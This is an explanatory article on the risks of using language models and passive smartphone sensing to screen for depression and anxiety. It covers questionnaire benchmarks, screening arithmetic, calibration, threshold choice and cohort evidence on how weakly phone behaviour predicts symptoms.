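# Risks of using language models to screen for anxiety and depression from phone behaviour data

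## How phone data become an estimate of anxiety or depression

A smartphone records where it is, how far it moves, when its screen lights up, which apps open, and how many calls come in and go out, all without any effort from its owner. Researchers call the collection of such phone behaviour data passive sensing. When they use the data to describe a person's health, they call it digital phenotyping. They have looked for signs of depression and anxiety in phone data for more than a decade. More recently, they have used large language models, the general text systems behind chatbots, to estimate a person's anxiety or depression from the data. An estimate may be a label ("moderate"), a score or a written summary.

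Much of the interest is in screening, which means testing people not known to have a condition to decide who needs a fuller examination. Screening differs from diagnosis, in which a clinician establishes that someone has a disorder, and from monitoring, which follows people already in care.

### What phones record, and why it might track mood

Zhang, Kojima and D'Alfonso (2024), in *AWARE Narrator and the Utilization of Large Language Models*, list what one research app can log: apps opened, notifications, battery level, calls and messages, location, screen locks, typing, and nearby Bluetooth devices and wifi networks. The app encrypts phone numbers but keeps the text of notifications and typing unless someone switches masking on. Their software then turns each entry into a time-stamped line of English. One student's morning includes three calls to "person 6" that began within about half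 a minute, from a street 3,099.9 metres from home. The last call lasted 610 seconds.

Most studies reduce such logs to daily numbers, and researchers choose how to define each one. In *Using Smartphone-Tracked Behavioral Markers to Recognize Depression and Anxiety Symptoms*, Aalbers, Costanzo and colleagues (2026) studied 217 Dutch adults. They counted a place as a "stay point" if the person stayed within 150 metres of it for more than 30 minutes. A journey between two stay points counted only if it lasted at least half an hour, so someone who walks 25 minutes to work and back every day would be recorded as making no journeys. The team had to exclude iPhone owners because Apple's operating system does not let researchers log app use.

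Researchers link these numbers to mood through symptoms. Changes in sleep and activity are among the diagnostic criteria for depression, and a phone left unused from midnight to seven shows roughly when its owner slept. People who lose interest in things tend to go out less. Agoraphobia and social phobia involve avoiding certain places and situations, so Aalbers and colleagues expected people with these disorders to spend more time at home. Researchers use time in messaging apps as a proxy for social contact.

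Phone use itself is harder to interpret. Aalbers and colleagues cite limited evidence linking longer use with depression. Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built the system in *OAK-Mind* on the assumption that a modest increase in phone interaction can mean depression is easing, while more screen time and more unlocking go with higher anxiety. Someone who picks up the phone more often this month than last could therefore be getting better or worse, depending on the condition and on which paper one follows. Cohort studies report only weak associations in any case.

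### The questionnaires behind the estimates

Researchers usually check an estimate against a form that the person fills in. In *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions*, Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 65 studies, of which 41 relied on validated clinical scales and nine on clinician-confirmed diagnoses. Three questionnaires recur in work on depression and anxiety. On each, people rate how often a problem has bothered them over the last two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day).

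| Questionnaire | Covers | Items | Total | Usual bands | Usual cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Depression | 9 | 0–27 | Mild from 5, moderate from 10, moderately severe from 15, severe from 20 | 10 |
| GAD-7 | Anxiety | 7 | 0–21 | Mild from 5, moderate from 10, severe from 15 | 10 |
| PHQ-4 | Both | 4 | 0–12 | Mild from 3, moderate from 6, severe from 9 | 3 on either half |

The first two items of the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire), as reprinted in Santa Clara County's *Patient Health Questionnaire PHQ 9* (2024), cover little interest or pleasure in doing things and feeling down, depressed or hopeless. The next five cover sleep, tiredness, appetite, feeling bad about oneself and concentration. The eighth covers unusual slowness or restlessness, and the ninth covers thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. The version in Concussions Ontario's *PHQ-9* (2025) ends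 with an unscored question about how much these problems interfere with work, life at home and getting along with other people.

The GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale) covers nervousness, worry that the person cannot stop, worry about many things, trouble relaxing, restlessness, irritability and fear that something awful might happen. Guidance from the University of Washington (2017) recommends further evaluation at a score of 10 or more. The PHQ-4 takes the two core items from each of the longer forms.

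None of the three is a diagnosis. Two measures describe how closely a questionnaire matches a diagnosis. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the questionnaire flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. Against semi-structured psychiatric interviews, a PHQ-9 cut-off of 10 has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, according to *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (2025). Sensitivity is lower, at 67 to 75%, against fully structured interviews, according to *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* (2025). A model that reproduced PHQ-9 scores perfectly would also reproduce these errors.

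Phone data can also stand in for only some of the items. They reflect sleep and may reflect tiredness or restlessness, but they hardly reflect guilt or appetite. Location, steps and screen time contain nothing that corresponds to the ninth item. The PHQ-4 has no item on sleep or movement, so a model that estimates its score must infer feelings from behaviour.

Studies disagree on the severity bands for the PHQ-4. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models*, count totals of 0 to 3 as normal, but the standard normal band is 0 to 2. A student who scores 3 is therefore classed as normal in their data rather than as having mild symptoms.

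### How a language model receives the data

Language models take in text, and phone data are mostly numbers, so the simplest approach is to write the numbers out. Feng and colleagues give each measure a readable name with its unit, put the days in order, and arrange the data in a text table with a row for each day and a column for each measure. Zhang, Teng and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs to Predict Affective States via Smartphone Sensor Features*, wrote short English descriptions of 77 daily measures from ten Australian students. A single week came to about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

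A zero-shot prompt gives the model the data and the task but no solved example. In the students' version, the model received a week of activity and had to score ten feelings, including "nervous" and "afraid", from 1 to 5. It could rely only on what it had learned in training about how people behave when they feel that way.

A few-shot prompt includes examples, which are other stretches of data with the right answer attached. Zhang, Teng and colleagues supplied between one and ten scored weeks from the same student. Feng and colleagues chose either the most recent examples or those most similar to the case being assessed. Both designs are a problem for screening because a person who has never filled in a questionnaire has no scored weeks to supply.

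In fine-tuning, developers change the model itself by training it further on many records, each paired with a score. Feng and colleagues used a low-compute variant called low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original parameters and trains only small matrices added to some of the layers.

A language model can also take in phone data without having it written out as text. Feng and colleagues trained a separate network, an encoder, by hiding some values in the behaviour sequences and having the network reconstruct them. A small connecting layer then converts the encoder's output into vectors like those the language model uses to represent words, and the model receives these alongside the written instructions. The same approach suits raw signals such as motion-sensor traces, which would be extremely long as text. But nobody can read the vectors to see what the model received, as they could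 with a table.

Ji and colleagues use several prompted instances of one model, which they call agents. Four agents each compare one type of behaviour (sleep, physical activity, mobility or phone use) across two 14-day windows at least 50 days apart, then write a few sentences on what has changed. Their prompts briefly state which patterns research has linked to depression or anxiety. A fifth agent merges the four accounts. A sixth works through the relevant PHQ-4 items and returns "improved", "stable" or "worsened" with a reason. The system needs the person's questionnaire score from the first window, so it can estimate change but cannot detect illness in someone without that score. It is a monitoring tool, though its output could be mistaken for a screening result.

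The wording of the published prompts for depression could also affect the verdicts. The sleep agent's prompt includes the instruction "Treat partial easing as meaningful improvement", and the other three prompts have close equivalents. None has a matching instruction about partial worsening. Ji and colleagues don't report testing whether this biases the verdicts towards improvement, which would be the more dangerous direction.

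Whatever the method, researchers then score the model's answers. Plain accuracy can make a useless model look good. In the student records that Feng and colleagues used, 62% of samples fell in the normal band, so a program that always answered "normal" would be right 62% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the sensitivities for each class, would be only 25%. Macro-F1 also gives each class equal weight. It combines sensitivity (called recall in machine-learning papers) with the share of the model's answers for that class that are correct, then averages the results across classes. The same program would score about 0.19 out of 1. External validation means testing a model on people, places, phones or years other than those it was built on.

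### A worked example

Take an invented woman of 34, Mara, whose phone yields these readings:

| Day | Sleep (hours) | Steps | Time at home (hours) | Unlocks | Outgoing calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 8,120 | 13.1 | 64 | 3 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 7,650 | 13.8 | 71 | 2 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 9,040 | 12.5 | 58 | 4 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7,980 | 13.4 | 66 | 2 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 8,410 | 12.9 | 69 | 3 |
| 6 | 8.3 | 10,250 | 11.2 | 52 | 5 |
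| 7 | 8.0 | 6,870 | 15.6 | 55 | 2 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 2,310 | 20.7 | 88 | 1 |
| 9 | 5.8 | 1,140 | 23.2 | 97 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 980 | 23.6 | 104 | 1 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 1,420 | 22.9 | 99 | 0 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 1,760 | 22.1 | 93 | 1 |
| 13 | 8.8 | 1,530 | 22.8 | 81 | 0 |
| 14 | 9.1 | 1,890 | 22.0 | 85 | 1 |

A zero-shot prompt would consist of this table and an instruction such as "These are 14 days of smartphone data from one adult, oldest day first. Estimate the PHQ-9 total this person would report today, and give your reasons in two sentences."

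A plausible output is: "Estimated PHQ-9: 13 (moderate). In the second week, steps fall by about 80%, time at home rises above 22 hours a day, and outgoing calls nearly stop. Sleep becomes short, then long. These changes fit low energy, loss of interest and withdrawal."

Every statement about the numbers is correct, but Mara sprained her ankle on the morning of day 8. She is bored, sleeps badly because the ankle hurts, and would score 4. Ji and colleagues raise a similar case, in which an agent accurately describes reduced mobility but the cause is an injury or a change of schedule.

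The other methods would handle her fortnight differently. A few-shot prompt might include two weeks in January when she had flu and scored 3, which could lower the estimate. Weekly averages, a format that Feng and colleagues also tried, would reduce the second week's sleep to a single figure of 6.8 hours and hide the swing from 5.5 to 9.1. Gaps in the record can also distort the estimate. In the full sample output that Ji and colleagues publish, the activity agent lists "less extreme data loss" in the later window among its signs of re-engagement, so more reliable recording by the phone can be mistaken for an improvement in the person's health.

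### Where an estimate could enter care

The harm an error does depends on who receives the estimate. In a self-check, only the user sees it. *Harnessing Digital Phenotyping for Early Self-Detection of Psychological Distress* (Zakai and Alharthi, 2025) describes a prototype self-check that looks for early signs of distress in young people's phone data. Mara would know about her ankle and could dismiss the result. Someone unsure whether their low mood "counts" has no similar knowledge to check the result against, and may conclude from a negative result that it doesn't.

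Population screening applies the same estimate to everyone in a group, such as all the students at a university, most of whom have not sought help. Each false alarm worries someone and takes up a clinic appointment, and larger groups produce more false alarms. Some designers of these tools reject population screening partly for this reason.

Triage ranks people who have already asked for help. If a counselling service has sixty names on its waiting list, an estimate that is too low may delay a severely depressed person's treatment by several weeks. The effect on their treatment is similar to that of wrongly telling them they are well.

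An estimate can also go to a clinician who already treats the patient, as a summary of the weeks between appointments. *Predicting and Monitoring Symptoms in Patients Diagnosed With Depression Using Smartphone Data* (2024) falls into this category, as do systems that track change from an earlier score. The clinician can clear up an error in a minute by asking about the ankle, but the error is more serious if the clinician adjusts the medication without asking.

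### The case for phone-based screening

Proponents of phone-based screening first point out that doctors miss many cases of depression. Aalbers and colleagues cite figures showing that general practitioners recognise 47.3 to 50.1% of them. Many patients do not recover on their own in the short term, and longer untreated illness is associated with worse outcomes.

Clinics rarely hand out questionnaires, and *Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech using a multimodal benchmark* (2026) calls the result a "snapshot" that can miss day-to-day changes. Interviews and questionnaires also depend on what people remember. Phones, by contrast, record all the time, and most people already own one. Zakai and Alharthi expect the greatest benefit in poorer regions with few mental health services, because the method is cheap and scales easily. Feng and colleagues hope to forecast problems early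 enough to prevent them. Ji and colleagues argue that language models in particular can work without a large set of labelled records, which are hard to obtain, and can give reasons in plain language.

Doctors ordinarily miss about half of cases, but a nine-item questionnaire already does much better, so missed cases are not a reason to prefer phone data to questionnaires. Questionnaires can also be given often. The student study whose data Feng and colleagues analysed sent participants the PHQ-4 on their phones every week. Grading a model against the PHQ-9 doesn't remove the problem of faulty memory either, because PHQ-9 answers depend on memory. The case for phone data is stronger for people who won't fill in forms or who stop after a few weeks, since phone data might be the only regular signal available for them.

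### Four risks

The simplest risk is wrong classification, where the estimate puts a person in the wrong group, as Mara's 13 did. How often this happens among the people a test flags depends on its positive predictive value, the chance that a flagged person has the condition. Negative predictive value is the chance that a cleared person does not have it.

False reassurance harms people who are unwell by leading them to believe that nothing is wrong. A man with severe depression might still commute, keep regular hours and answer his messages because his job requires it, so his fortnight would look like Mara's first week. An app with no information about his thoughts of suicide could then show him "no sign of depression", and he might cancel the appointment he had finally made.

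Screening can expose a person's private life even when the estimate is right. The measures that Ji and colleagues drew from one student dataset include hours spent in other people's dormitory rooms, at places of worship and at health facilities. A student who agrees to a mood check may not realise that anyone who obtains her data, lawfully or not, can also see where she sleeps on Fridays.

Overreliance means following an estimate despite available evidence that should have raised doubts about it. For example, a doctor might read a fluent paragraph that ends in "likely improved" and move the next appointment from two weeks away to eight, even though the patient describes crying most evenings. The written reasons may make overreliance more likely because they resemble a colleague's note. Ji and colleagues did not test whether their system's narratives describe the sensor data accurately, or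 how people would use the narratives to review a prediction.

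## What the arithmetic of screening implies

### Predictive values in a general population

Suppose a health service runs a phone-based test for depression on 10,000 adults, 10% of whom are depressed. The test's sensitivity and specificity are both 75%. These accuracy figures are a fair guess, perhaps a generous one. Aalbers and colleagues cite sensitivities of 72.5 to 75% from earlier phone studies, though their own model did worse.

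| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 750 | 2,250 | 3,000 |
| Cleared | 250 | 6,750 | 7,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 750 out of 3,000, or 25%, so three flags in four are false alarms. The negative predictive value is 6,750 out of 7,000, or 96.4%. For any sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and prevalence *p* (the share of people who have the condition), the formulas are:

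PPV = *Se* × *p* / [*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)]

NPV = *Sp* × (1 − *p*) / [*Sp* × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *Se*) × *p*]

The test flags 75% of depressed people and 25% of healthy people, so a flag triples the odds of depression, from 1:9 to 3:9. A clear result divides the odds by three, to 1:27.

An app could truthfully tell each of the 7,000 people it clears that they have a 96% chance of not being depressed. Most people would take that as close to certainty, but the figure is high mainly because depression is uncommon. Since 90% of the 10,000 people are well, an app that cleared everyone without looking at any data would be right 90% of the time. The test adds only 6.4 points to that, and the people it reassures include a quarter of those who are depressed.

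Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A user who has just seen her result wants the predictive value, which is the probability that the result is right. The service also needs the sensitivity, because the 250 people with depression whom the screen missed may now put off asking for help.

### The same test in a clinic

If 10,000 people attending clinics where 40% are depressed take the same test, it flags 3,000 of the 4,000 depressed people and 1,500 of the 6,000 others, so the positive predictive value rises to 67%. It clears 5,500 people, of whom 1,000, or 18%, are depressed. That is five times the risk after a clear result in the general population. A developer who quoted the general population's negative predictive value of 96.4% to a clinic would badly mislead it, even though the test had not changed.

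The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting, but they may change. Inoue, Tanaka and colleagues (2012) found in *Utility and limitations of PHQ-9 in a clinic specializing in psychiatric care* that the PHQ-9 had high sensitivity but lower specificity among psychiatric patients. Patients without depression may have other disorders that disturb sleep and concentration, and these disorders could also affect phone data.

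### Scoring people every week

A phone can supply data for a new estimate every week at almost no cost. Suppose the weekly false-alarm rate is 5%, instead of the 25% in the example above, and each week is independent of the others. A healthy person would then have a 6.9% chance (0.95^52) of getting through a year without a false alarm, so about 93% of healthy people would get at least one. At a weekly rate of 25%, 90% would get at least one within eight weeks.

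A person's weekly estimates are not independent. The model may wrongly classify someone as depressed every week because they work nights or have a disability that means they rarely leave home. A sprained ankle can affect the estimates for several weeks. If each weekly estimate uses two weeks of data, consecutive estimates share half their data.

In the extreme case, the same 5% of healthy people get a flag every week and nobody else ever does, so 5% get a flag within the year instead of 93%. The true figure is between the two. Suppose a tenth of healthy people have habits that trigger a flag in 41% of weeks, while the rest get one in 1% of weeks. The average is still 5% a week, but 47% of healthy people get a flag within the year.

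In all three cases, 9,000 healthy people get a total of 23,400 false alarms a year, and only the distribution changes. In the mixed case, the unlucky tenth get about 21 each and would probably learn to ignore flags, including any later one that was correct.

Repeating the test every week catches fewer missed cases than it would if the weekly results were independent. With independent results, a test with 75% sensitivity would miss only 6% of depressed people after two weeks. But a severely depressed man who keeps up his usual routine looks well every week, so scoring him 52 times is little more likely to flag him than scoring him once.

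One response is to compare people with their own past. Aalbers and colleagues distinguish between systems that separate ill people from well people and systems that look for changes within one person. The second kind should stop flagging the night worker every week, but it needs a record from when the person was well. Someone who was already depressed when they installed the app has no such record.

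### Copying a questionnaire that also errs

The 75% figures above describe how well the test matches a diagnosis. If a study instead measures how well the test matches a questionnaire, the questionnaire's own errors add to the test's errors.

The best evidence on those errors is *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021), which pooled individual records from 100 studies covering 44,503 people, 10% of whom had major depression. At the usual cut-off of 10, sensitivity and specificity were again both 85% when measured against semi-structured interviews, which trained clinicians conduct and which come closest to an ordinary diagnosis. Against fully structured interviews, which need no clinical judgement, sensitivity was only 64% and specificity was 88%. Fully structured interviews tend to produce false diagnoses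 of depression, which makes the questionnaire appear to miss more cases. Among people not already diagnosed or in treatment, the group that screening is meant for, specificity against semi-structured interviews rose to 89% and sensitivity did not change.

Suppose the questionnaire has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, and a model agrees with it 75% of the time for both high and low scorers. Of 100 depressed people, 85 score 10 or more, and the model flags 75% of them, or 63.75. The other 15 score below 10, and the model flags 25% of them, or 3.75. Those flags disagree with the questionnaire but are correct, because these people are depressed. The model's sensitivity against diagnosis is therefore 67.5%. The same calculation for healthy people gives a specificity of 67.5%.

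In the population of 10,000, this model flags 3,600 people. Of these, 1,650 score 10 or more on the PHQ-9, so a paper that checked the model against the questionnaire would report a positive predictive value of 46%. But only 675 of the 3,600 (19%) have major depression. The gap is wide because the questionnaire flags 22% of the population, when only 10% have major depression.

These calculations assume that the model's errors are unrelated to the questionnaire's. If both misclassify the same people, the true result is worse than calculated. For example, a chronic physical illness can reduce a person's daily steps and also cause the tiredness and poor sleep that raise a PHQ-9 score. The true result is better than calculated if phone data are sometimes right where the questionnaire is wrong, but researchers can only find this out by interviewing people.

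The starting point is weaker for anxiety. *How accurate are GAD-7 and GAD-2 questionnaires for detecting anxiety disorders?* (Aktürk, Fomenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 48 studies. At a cut-off of 10, the GAD-7 had a sensitivity of 64% for generalised anxiety disorder and 48% for any anxiety disorder, with a specificity of 91% for both. The review describes these figures as rough averages because the studies varied widely. On the same assumptions as before, a model that agreed with the GAD-7 75% of the time would detect 49% of people with an anxiety disorder and flag about 30% of those without one.

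### Calibration

Some models give a probability instead of a label. Such a model is well calibrated if, among the people it gives a 30% chance of depression, about 30% are depressed. A model can rank ill people above well ones and still be poorly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the ranking unchanged but make the advice useless. In the paper's example, a model for ovarian tumours gave a random malignant case a higher probability than a random benign one 91% of the time, yet there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

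Many phone studies recruit ill and healthy people in roughly equal numbers. Aalbers and colleagues, for example, studied 109 people with symptoms and 108 without. In a half-and-half sample, a person flagged by the 75%/75% test has a 75% chance of being ill. In a population where 10% are ill, that chance falls to 25%. A model trained on the half-and-half sample will therefore greatly overstate the risk in that population unless someone corrects its probabilities.

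Language models can be poorly calibrated even before such a change of setting. *Cite What You Explore* (2026) tested language-model risk scores for eight diseases using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for well). The raw scores did worse than giving everyone the disease's prevalence as their risk. Recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities using cases with known outcomes, improved the scores. Using the recalibrated scores to choose patients for follow-up had a higher net benefit (explained below) than reviewing everyone. But recalibration needs labelled records from people like those the service will screen, and one attraction of language models was that they would need few such records.

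### Choosing a threshold

The probability of illness at which a service should act depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a missed case does *r* times as much harm as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile when the probability exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a missed cancer that is four times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure, which sets the threshold at 20%. If a missed case of depression is nine times as harmful as a needless appointment, the threshold is 10%.

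Net benefit uses the same judgement to score a whole test. For *n* people and a threshold *t*, it is:

Net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

At a threshold of 10%, the weight *t*/(1 − *t*) is one ninth, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. The phone test produces 750 true positives and 2,250 false positives per 10,000 people, so its score is 750 − 2,250/9 = 500, or 0.05 per person. Screening nobody scores zero. The table compares the phone test with the PHQ-9 at a prevalence of 10%, using accuracy figures for the PHQ-9 that Negeri and colleagues measured against semi-structured interviews.

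| Approach, per 10,000 people | Missed cases | False alarms | Net benefit if a miss is 19 times as bad | 9 times as bad | 4 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9, cut-off 7 | 50 | 2,880 | 798 | 630 | 230 |
| PHQ-9, cut-off 10 | 150 | 1,350 | 779 | 700 | 513 |
| PHQ-9, cut-off 11 | 190 | 1,080 | 753 | 690 | 540 |
| Phone test, 75%/75% | 250 | 2,250 | 632 | 500 | 188 |
| Examine everyone | 0 | 9,000 | 526 | 0 | −1,250 |

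The best cut-off rises from 7 to 10 to 11 as misses become less harmful relative to false alarms. The usual cut-off of 10 maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, but Negeri and colleagues say there is no clinical reason to choose a cut-off that way.

The phone test is better than both screening nobody and examining everyone only if a miss is between 3 and 27 times as bad as a false alarm. Below 3, the false alarms outweigh the detected cases, and above 27, examining everyone is better. For the 67.5% model that copies the questionnaire, the range narrows to about 4 to 19. The PHQ-9 at a cut-off of 10 is better than the phone test at any ratio, because it misses fewer cases and raises fewer false alarms.

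Developers sometimes choose the ratio with little discussion. *Preparing for the bedside*, a paper on a model for postpartum depression, keeps the threshold below 50% on the assumption that follow-up does minimal harm and has a tolerable cost. That may be reasonable if follow-up is a phone call from a nurse, but it would be harder to defend if each false alarm took an appointment from someone on a waiting list. Net benefit also assumes that detecting a case helps the patient, which only trials can establish.

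Small studies add another error when they choose a cut-off and measure its accuracy on the same people. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people from the pooled PHQ-9 data. The "best" cut-off ranged from 2 to 21 across these samples, which overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points on average. With 1,000 people per sample, the overstatement fell to 1.8 points. Phone studies have 82 participants on average, according to Aalbers and colleagues, so those that choose a cut-off using their own data face the same problem.

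Van Calster and colleagues warn against judging medical models by accuracy, balanced accuracy or F1, summary scores common in machine-learning papers, because none of them accounts for the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms. When they recalibrated the ovarian model, its probabilities improved but most of these scores got worse.

### What a second test can repair

Defenders of phone-based screening reasonably respond to the false-alarm figures by pointing out that nobody needs to act on a flag alone. Aalbers and colleagues suggest using phone data to trigger a PHQ-9 depression questionnaire when symptoms seem most likely. The questionnaire takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing.

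If the two tests' errors are independent, giving the PHQ-9 to everyone the phone test flags raises the positive predictive value from 25% to 65%. The PHQ-9 clears 85% of the 2,250 people wrongly flagged by the phone test, leaving about 338. It still flags about 638 of the 750 who were rightly flagged.

Following up with the PHQ-9 helps much less if the model has only learned to copy the questionnaire. The model then flags many of the healthy people who score 10 or more, and the PHQ-9 will flag them again. For the 67.5% model, about 1,013 false alarms remain after the second test and the positive predictive value is 39%, the same as giving everyone the PHQ-9. Removing those false alarms takes a clinical interview, which costs much more.

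Neither version helps the 250 depressed people the phone test missed, because they never get the questionnaire. The questionnaire also misses about 112 of the other 750, which raises the total missed to about 362. Giving everyone the PHQ-9 from the start would have missed 150. The service could also send the questionnaire to everyone the phone test cleared, but then everyone would be filling it in and the phone test would save no effort.

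A first test can still be useful if it misses very few cases. Levis, Sun, He and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of the PHQ-2 alone and in combination with the PHQ-9*, studied a sequence in which people answer the first two PHQ-9 questions, and only those who reach a low cut-off of 2 answer the rest. The sequence had similar sensitivity to the full PHQ-9 and spared 57% of people from completing it. A phone test that misses a quarter of cases cannot match that sensitivity, however good the second test is.

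How much the missed cases matter depends on what would have happened without the phone test. If nobody would have sent these 10,000 people a questionnaire, the test leads the service to about 638 cases it would not have found, and the people it misses are no worse off as long as they get no result from the app. They are worse off if the app wrongly clears them, or if the service stops handing out questionnaires because it has the app.

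## What phone behaviour reveals: cohort studies

The examples above assumed a phone test with 75% sensitivity and specificity. Cohort studies, which record people's phone behaviour and their symptoms over the same period, show whether real data support that assumption. Most of the recent ones use conventional machine learning and report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen person with symptoms a higher score than a randomly chosen person without them, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

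If the scores of people with and without depression follow bell curves of the same width, a test with 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity has an AUC of about 0.83. An AUC of 0.65 corresponds to about 61% for both sensitivity and specificity. Where 10% of people are depressed, a person flagged by that weaker test has about a 15% chance of being depressed.

### What phone data add to simpler information

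Some recent studies report AUCs above 0.8, but usually with models that also use people's own accounts of how they feel. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphone-based digital phenotyping for detection of high-risk depression and anxiety*, followed 455 Korean adults for 28 days. An app logged location every 15 minutes and motion every second. It also asked for daily ratings of mood, energy and anxiety, and a weekly PHQ-9 and GAD-7. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, used the previous two weeks of data to identify people scoring 10 or more on the PHQ-9. Its AUC was 0.65 with phone data alone, 0.72 with the daily ratings alone and 0.82 with both.

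The rise from 0.72 to 0.82 is the study's best evidence that phone data add useful information, but it is uncertain. Only 55 people were in the high-scoring group, so each of the five rounds of testing had about 11 of them, and the results varied by around 0.1 from round to round.

The abstract also gives an average precision of 0.86 to 0.91 for depression, but these figures probably measure how well the models found low scorers, who were 80% of the participants. Average precision is the share of flags that are correct, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. A model that guesses gets roughly the prevalence of the group it is looking for, which is about 0.2 for high scorers. The phone-only model got 0.78, far more than one would expect for that group from an AUC of 0.65. If the figures do describe low scorers, they don't show that the models would raise few false alarms for depression.

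The average differences between the groups were mostly in the expected direction. High scorers' phones typically stopped moving for the night at about 02:30, an hour later than low scorers' phones. On Mondays, high scorers spent about 59% of their time at home and low scorers 56%. A difference of three percentage points between group averages is very weak evidence about any one person.

Aalbers and colleagues asked whether phone data add anything to age, sex and years of education. They started with 46 measures of location and app use, but only one, the number of journeys, proved useful in every split of the data. Models using that measure alone had a median AUC of 0.60 or 0.61, against 0.51 or 0.52 for models using demographic data, but the difference was not statistically significant. They chose the single measure after seeing how larger models performed on the test data, which they acknowledge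 may have inflated the result. They calculated that a convincing test would need more than 600 people, nearly three times as many as they had.

Demographic data were easy to outperform in that sample because the groups with and without symptoms were similar in age and education. *Large-scale digital phenotyping* (Zhang, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) was a much larger study and a harder test. It analysed data from 10,129 people, mostly in the UK, who wore Fitbits. The devices recorded sleep, steps and heart rate, some of which a phone can't measure. The table shows how much of the variation in questionnaire scores each set of data explained.

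| Information given to the model | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Fitbit data | 15% | 8% |
| Demographic and health data | 15% | 12% |
| Two mood ratings | 31% | 24% |
| Mood ratings, demographic and health data | 38% | 31% |
| All of the above | 41% | 31% |

Participants rated their mood on two sliders, one from displeasure to pleasure and one from tired to awake. These ratings explained about twice as much of the variation in depression as two weeks of Fitbit data, and three times as much for anxiety. When the model already included the ratings and the demographic and health data, adding the Fitbit data explained three more percentage points of the variation in depression and no more of the variation in anxiety.

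Early studies suggested much stronger links. Kim, Kim and colleagues cite a 2015 study of 28 people in which measures from location and phone use had a correlation of −0.63 with PHQ-9 scores, compared with −0.24 between daily steps and depression among the Fitbit wearers. Small samples are more likely to produce large correlations by chance, and journals and later authors tend to give large correlations more attention.

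### Anxiety

Researchers have studied anxiety less than depression, and generalised anxiety has been especially hard to detect. *Automated Screening for Social Anxiety, Generalized Anxiety, and Depression* (Di Matteo, Fotinos and colleagues, 2021) reports on 84 Canadian adults whose Android phones recorded location, screen use, light and short samples of sound for two weeks. The researchers used the same eight measures in a separate model for each condition. The models performed better than chance for depression (AUC 0.72) and social anxiety (0.64), but not for generalised anxiety (0.55).

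Their explanation is that the conditions affect behaviour differently. Social anxiety and depression can both reduce the number of places people visit. People with generalised anxiety tend to worry, distract themselves or try to suppress their thoughts, all of which they can do while keeping to a normal routine. The phones recorded when the screen was on but not which apps were open, so the researchers could not tell distraction from work.

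The depression result also relied on the microphone. Two of the strongest predictors were how often the recordings contained speech and what share of the recorded words were about death. An app that collects only location and screen use can't measure either.

Five years later, phone data still predict generalised anxiety poorly. In the Korean cohort, models using phone data alone had AUCs of 0.54 to 0.63 for a GAD-7 score of 10 or more. A random forest that combined phone data with other inputs reached 0.86, but one of those inputs was the person's own daily rating of anxiety. Kim, Kim and colleagues warn that such ratings overlap with the questionnaire the model predicts. An app that asks people to rate their anxiety every day may be useful, but most of its predictive information comes from those ratings rather than from phone behaviour.

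### Differences between people and changes within one person

Depressed people may walk less, on average, than people who are well, but this does not show whether one person is more depressed in the weeks when she walks less than usual. A retired man who walks 2,000 steps a day may be well, while a postal worker who drops from 20,000 steps a day to 12,000 may be depressed.

Monitoring has to detect changes within one patient, which is harder than finding the differences between people that screening mostly relies on. A person who fills in a questionnaire every fortnight provides only 26 scores a year to learn from. The changes are often small compared with the questionnaire's measurement error, and a holiday, a new job or a cold can alter phone behaviour as much as a change in symptoms does.

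A model can appear to track changes in a person's depression when it has mainly learned who is usually depressed. Chung, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Using Digital Phenotyping for Depression Screening in Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, report an AUC of 0.88 for 147 older Koreans with smartwatches. They trained the model on the first 80% of each person's monthly records and tested it on the rest, so everyone in the test data was also in the training data. Differences between people were larger than changes within each person. The model also used survey data on loneliness, anxiety and past depressive episodes. Its task was to separate months with a PHQ-9 score of 0 from months with any higher score, which is very different from finding people who need treatment.

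A personalised model usually needs at least one completed questionnaire from the user, so to be worth having it must beat a rule that assumes the person's first result never changes. Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, made this comparison with 650 American adults who completed the PHQ-8 (the PHQ-9 without its question on self-harm) over 16 weeks. Personalising their model raised its AUC from 0.55 to 0.68, but repeating each person's first PHQ-8 result for every later date gave an AUC above 0.80.

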